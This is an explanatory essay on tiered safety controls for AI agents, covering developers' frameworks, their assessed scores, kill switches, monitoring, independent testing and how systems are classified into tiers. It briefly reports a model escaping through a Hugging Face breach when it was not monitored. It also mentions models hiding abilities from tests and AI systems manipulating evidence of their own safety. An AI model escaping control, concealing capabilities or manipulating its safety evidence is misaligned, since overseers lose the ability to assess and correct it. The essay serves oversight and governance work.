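A refund agent and an agent that changes settings on an electricity network both need a kill switch. The main difference should be how much evidence each owner must have that the switch works. Existing schemes are uneven in how they increase the evidence they require. Frontier developers add security and monitoring for their most capable models, but they seldom promise an independent check. In a December 2025 assessment, twelve companies' safety frameworks received a median score of 18%.

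### What the developers' frameworks add at each level

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the abilities that would make a model more dangerous and describes the safeguards it plans for models that have them. The Google DeepMind row below describes the company's framework as of September 2025.

| Developer | What moves a model up | What the higher level adds |
|---|---|---|
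| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; the ability to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings; automation of AI research | A "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, covering more capable attackers at the upper thresholds |
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | At Critical, stronger safeguards during development as well as before release |
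| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Tighter security for the model's weights and a review of the safety case before release |

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy set a fixed list of required safeguards for each capability level, and the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced the lists with arguments and made most promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied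 on when making important decisions.

An argument can fit a new model better than a list written two years earlier. But it is much easier for an outsider to show that a company skipped an item on a list than to show that its argument isn't "strong".

The policy raises its demands in several ways. At first, the argument that a model won't commit sabotage can be simple and rest on what the model cannot do. Once models can automate AI research, the evidence must meet "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems may have manipulated it. The company must also defend against stronger attackers, starting with small teams and later including state-backed groups and its own staff, even the chief executive.

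More people must also approve the riskiest decisions. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve each risk report. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve it too. Requirements for independent review increase much less. Outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and has a public version that omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

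OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the company's High and Critical levels. A model is Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that lacked stronger security and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release two days after that.

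The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. The Astra case partly supports this. Although OpenAI acted quickly and on suspicion, it worked out many of the controls only when it needed them. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI also has a second scheme, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for weapons and hacking, so the same model can have two ratings that measure different things.

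These frameworks mainly cover the developers' own models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, drafted an annex in March 2026 for agents that could cause catastrophe, but the draft is not binding.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

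| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis is harder to fix, because even the best practices combined score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A regulator that wants to strengthen the top tiers soon should therefore probably start with who checks and who approves, since other industries already have ways to organise both.

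The study scores companies' written promises, so a company could gain points by writing more without changing what it does, and a careful company with a short document would score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

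### What should rise with the tier

**The checker's independence.** The more a company stands to lose from a bad result, the less anyone should rely on its own tests. A team can test its own email assistant, but someone who didn't build the refund agent should test it, and outsiders should choose the tests for the network agent. EU law doesn't follow this pattern, since it lets the makers of both recruitment tools and high-risk AI for electricity supply assess their own systems. OpenAI went beyond self-assessment with Astra, whose system card includes evaluations of the model's conduct by AISI and the safety lab Apollo Research.

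**Realism and frequency.** Chemical plants calculate how often to test a shutdown system from how reliable it must be. AI companies can rarely do that, but they can test after every significant change and set a maximum interval between tests. More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule for full assessments led teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them, and it moved to six months in October 2024. Higher tiers should therefore make tests more realistic before making them more frequent, for example by running one Saturday drill on the live system rather than four drills on a copy.

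**Speed of response.** The time allowed for a response should depend on how quickly the harm happens. Nobody needs to catch a poor draft email within minutes, but someone must stop a bad refund before the money leaves. Faults can spread through an electricity network in seconds, which is too fast for a person to react, so automatic limits have to act first and people decide when to restart.

The number of approvers should increase with the tier. One person can approve a large refund, but two should separately approve an unusual change to an electricity network, and the company should measure how many bad requests each of them catches.

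**The burden of proof** should shift to the agent's owner as the tiers rise. An agent in the lowest tier can run until someone finds a problem, but one in the highest tier should stay off until its owner has shown that it is safe enough. Doubt should count against the agent, as it did when OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety buffer, so that a model moves up a tier before its test score reaches the threshold. The buffer should be larger for higher tiers and for less accurate measurements. Suppose a model belongs in the top tier if it can solve at least 60% of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and testers try it on 150 of them. A model that can solve exactly 60% has an even chance of scoring lower and being placed in the tier below. Lowering the cut-off to about 53% reduces that chance to 5%, and lowering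 it to about 51% reduces it to 1%. The drawback is that more models that belong in the tier below will get the top tier's controls.

Tests alone can't always provide enough evidence of safety. If the network agent makes 50 changes a day and has passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.1%, or about 18 harmful changes a year. Separate equipment therefore has to reject any dangerous settings the agent requests.

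### Three agents in three tiers

The table combines material from several schemes, and no existing scheme contains all of it. The last column names the scheme each entry draws on, in order from the lower tier to the top. Some entries adapt a rule written for another kind of system.

| Control | Lower tier: drafts replies | Middle tier: issues refunds | Top tier: changes network settings | Drawn from |
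|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | One page by the team | Known and foreseeable risks, updated from experience in use | Each route to a blackout, with evidence for every barrier and a published outside review | Threat Modeling Manifesto; EU AI Act, Article 9; Anthropic's policy |
| Adversarial testing | The team tries to make it fail before release | People who didn't build it attack it before release and after significant changes | Outsiders choose the attacks and run them on a realistic simulator at least once a year | Frontier Model Forum; NIST; AISI's trials and EU trading rules |
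| Continuous monitoring | Logs kept for six months | A named person has 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, or pauses the agent | Alerts within five seconds, and an automatic block on repeated actions | EU AI Act, Article 26; OpenAI's new alert rules; EU trading rules |
| Human override | An employee can edit or discard every draft | An employee approves refunds above $200 | Two people separately approve any change outside preset limits | EU AI Act, Article 14; OpenAI's advice on agents; EU AI Act's rule for biometric matches |
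| Kill switch | A named person can turn it off | Staff can cut off its access to payments, and test this every year | Separate equipment cuts its control link, with tests as often as the required reliability demands | NIST; EU trading rules; IEC 61511 for chemical plants |

The drafting agent can embarrass a company or reveal a customer's address. It belongs in the lower tier only because an employee reads each reply before sending it. If staff send 300 drafts an hour without reading them, the agent is in effect writing to customers by itself and should move to a higher tier. Planting mistakes in some drafts would show whether staff are reading them.

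The refund agent suits what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget, where the shop measures the risk and chooses whichever controls bring it to an acceptable level. A shop that will accept $2,000 a week in bad refunds could lower the $200 cap, hold payments for longer or hire another reviewer. This works because bad refunds are common enough to count and the shop bears most of the loss.

The network agent's owner, however, can't measure whether one more control has reduced the number of blackouts, because blackouts are rare, and most of the harm falls on other people. For this agent, it makes more sense for a regulator to require certain controls whatever they cost, which is the alternative that Caputo and colleagues describe.

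Stopping the network agent also takes more planning. Its safe state is the last settings that operators approved, with the control room in charge. Staff who have watched the agent do the work for two years may have forgotten how to do it themselves. A good drill would disconnect the agent without warning on a night of low demand and check whether the operators can run the network. That could reach grade 4 on the verification scale without cutting off anyone's power.

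### Systems in the wrong tier

Top-tier controls don't protect anyone from a dangerous system that has been placed in a lower tier. Something like this happened before the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that escaped lacked monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

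Laws that sort models by computing power can make the same mistake. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If SB 53 counts operations as Kaplan does, its definition leaves those models out.

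The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to produce today, and the amount needed falls by two thirds each year. In a little over a year, a developer could produce the same ability without reaching California's threshold, and in a little over three years without reaching the EU's. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would also cover more harmless models. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable.

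Capability tests can catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train, provided that testers look for the right ability and the model doesn't hide it. For agents, sorting systems into tiers by use works better. A small, old model that controls a power station's circuit breakers can do more damage than a frontier model that drafts emails, and neither the computing power used to train it nor its test scores would reveal this.

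A sensible rule would place a system in the highest tier that any of the three measures indicates, so a low figure for computing power alone would never exempt it.

The number of copies matters too. A drafting agent used by 4,000 companies could give them all the same bad advice on the same morning, while a single copy would affect only one. Caputo and colleagues point out that society bears the combined risk from all developers, but most frameworks consider one developer at a time.

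### When to move a system

Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify a model repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training begins. Some controls have to start before the model is finished. For example, developers have to protect the weights from theft as soon as the weights exist. After release, a newly discovered jailbreak or a better set of tools can move a model into a higher tier even if its developer hasn't changed it.

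For agents, these events should lead to a review before the agent continues in its new form:

- it gets a new tool, a higher spending limit or access to another system;
- someone removes a human approval;
- its developer replaces the underlying model;
- a test or incident reveals an ability or behaviour that its threat model left out;
- many more people or companies begin to use it.

Small changes can matter a lot. If the shop raises its refund cap from $200 to $2,000, five bad refunds rather than fifty could reach the $10,000 shutdown trigger. The employee who used to have several minutes to notice a problem might then have only seconds.

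Moving a system up a tier should be quicker than moving it down. A credible suspicion should be enough to apply the higher tier's controls for a few weeks, as with Astra, because a mistake causes only some delay. Moving down should require new test results and the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from the change. Otherwise, a team under pressure to launch could move its agent down a tier and release it the next day.

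### How companies can avoid a tier

A company can avoid a tier without breaking any rule. It might describe the network agent as an efficiency tool, because efficiency features don't normally count as safety components under the amended EU AI Act. The exception for features whose failure would endanger people should defeat that argument, but the provider usually classifies its own system. A company could also split the work, so that one agent only "recommends" a setting and another program applies it automatically. Regulators should classify the whole arrangement by what it can do without a person involved.

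An employee's signature can serve the same purpose, so human approval should count towards a lower tier only if the company has shown that its reviewers catch planted errors.

Companies that write their own tiers can also move the boundaries. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold by speeding up research if overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim, and it logs each change publicly. But it changed the definition when its own models may have been approaching the threshold. An outside body should approve such changes, or at least compare the old and new wording and say which current models each would cover.

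### The case against heavier top tiers

Strong controls are expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, adds about 20% to the computing needed. That would add $100 million to work that otherwise takes $500 million of computing. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks. Restrictions on hacking ability also stop customers from finding and repairing flaws in their own systems. OpenAI accepts this, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

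These costs are a better reason to keep the top tier small than to weaken its controls. If 2% of a company's agents are in the top tier and monitoring raises their costs by a fifth, the company's total bill for running agents rises by 0.4%, assuming all its agents cost about the same to run. Developers can also give trusted security teams fuller access, although someone then has to check who those teams are.

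Heavy requirements also favour large companies. If an outside test costs $1 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it. Start-ups might abandon products that would have been safer than those of the large companies, and the large companies know this when they lobby for strict rules.

A start-up that wants to control an electricity network should have a tested kill switch, just as a small airline has to maintain its engines, because a blackout does the same damage whatever the size of the company that caused it. Lawmakers can still exempt small companies from some reporting, and SB 53 already reserves its framework duty for large developers. Governments could also reduce the disadvantage to small companies by paying for shared simulators and test teams.

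The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. Tiers give companies a list of things to prove, and people under pressure tend to produce whatever documents are required. A stricter tier might bring longer reports and more signatures while the kill switch stays untested. Anthropic gave up its fixed lists partly to avoid rigidity, but replacing a list with a 186-page report doesn't guarantee better controls either.

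Regulators can reduce this risk by asking companies for one page of results that shows when the last shutdown drill took place, how long it took, what share of planted errors reviewers caught and which faults remain unrepaired. Companies could still choose easy drills, so inspectors should sometimes arrive without notice and choose the drill themselves.

Anthropic's argument about competition applies here too. A developer that adopts strict top-tier controls alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the total risk might not fall. This counts more against relying on voluntary frameworks than against the controls themselves. Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Until such a system exists, a developer can adopt controls that cost little, such as naming a duty officer or testing its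 kill switch every few months, without giving its competitors much of an advantage.
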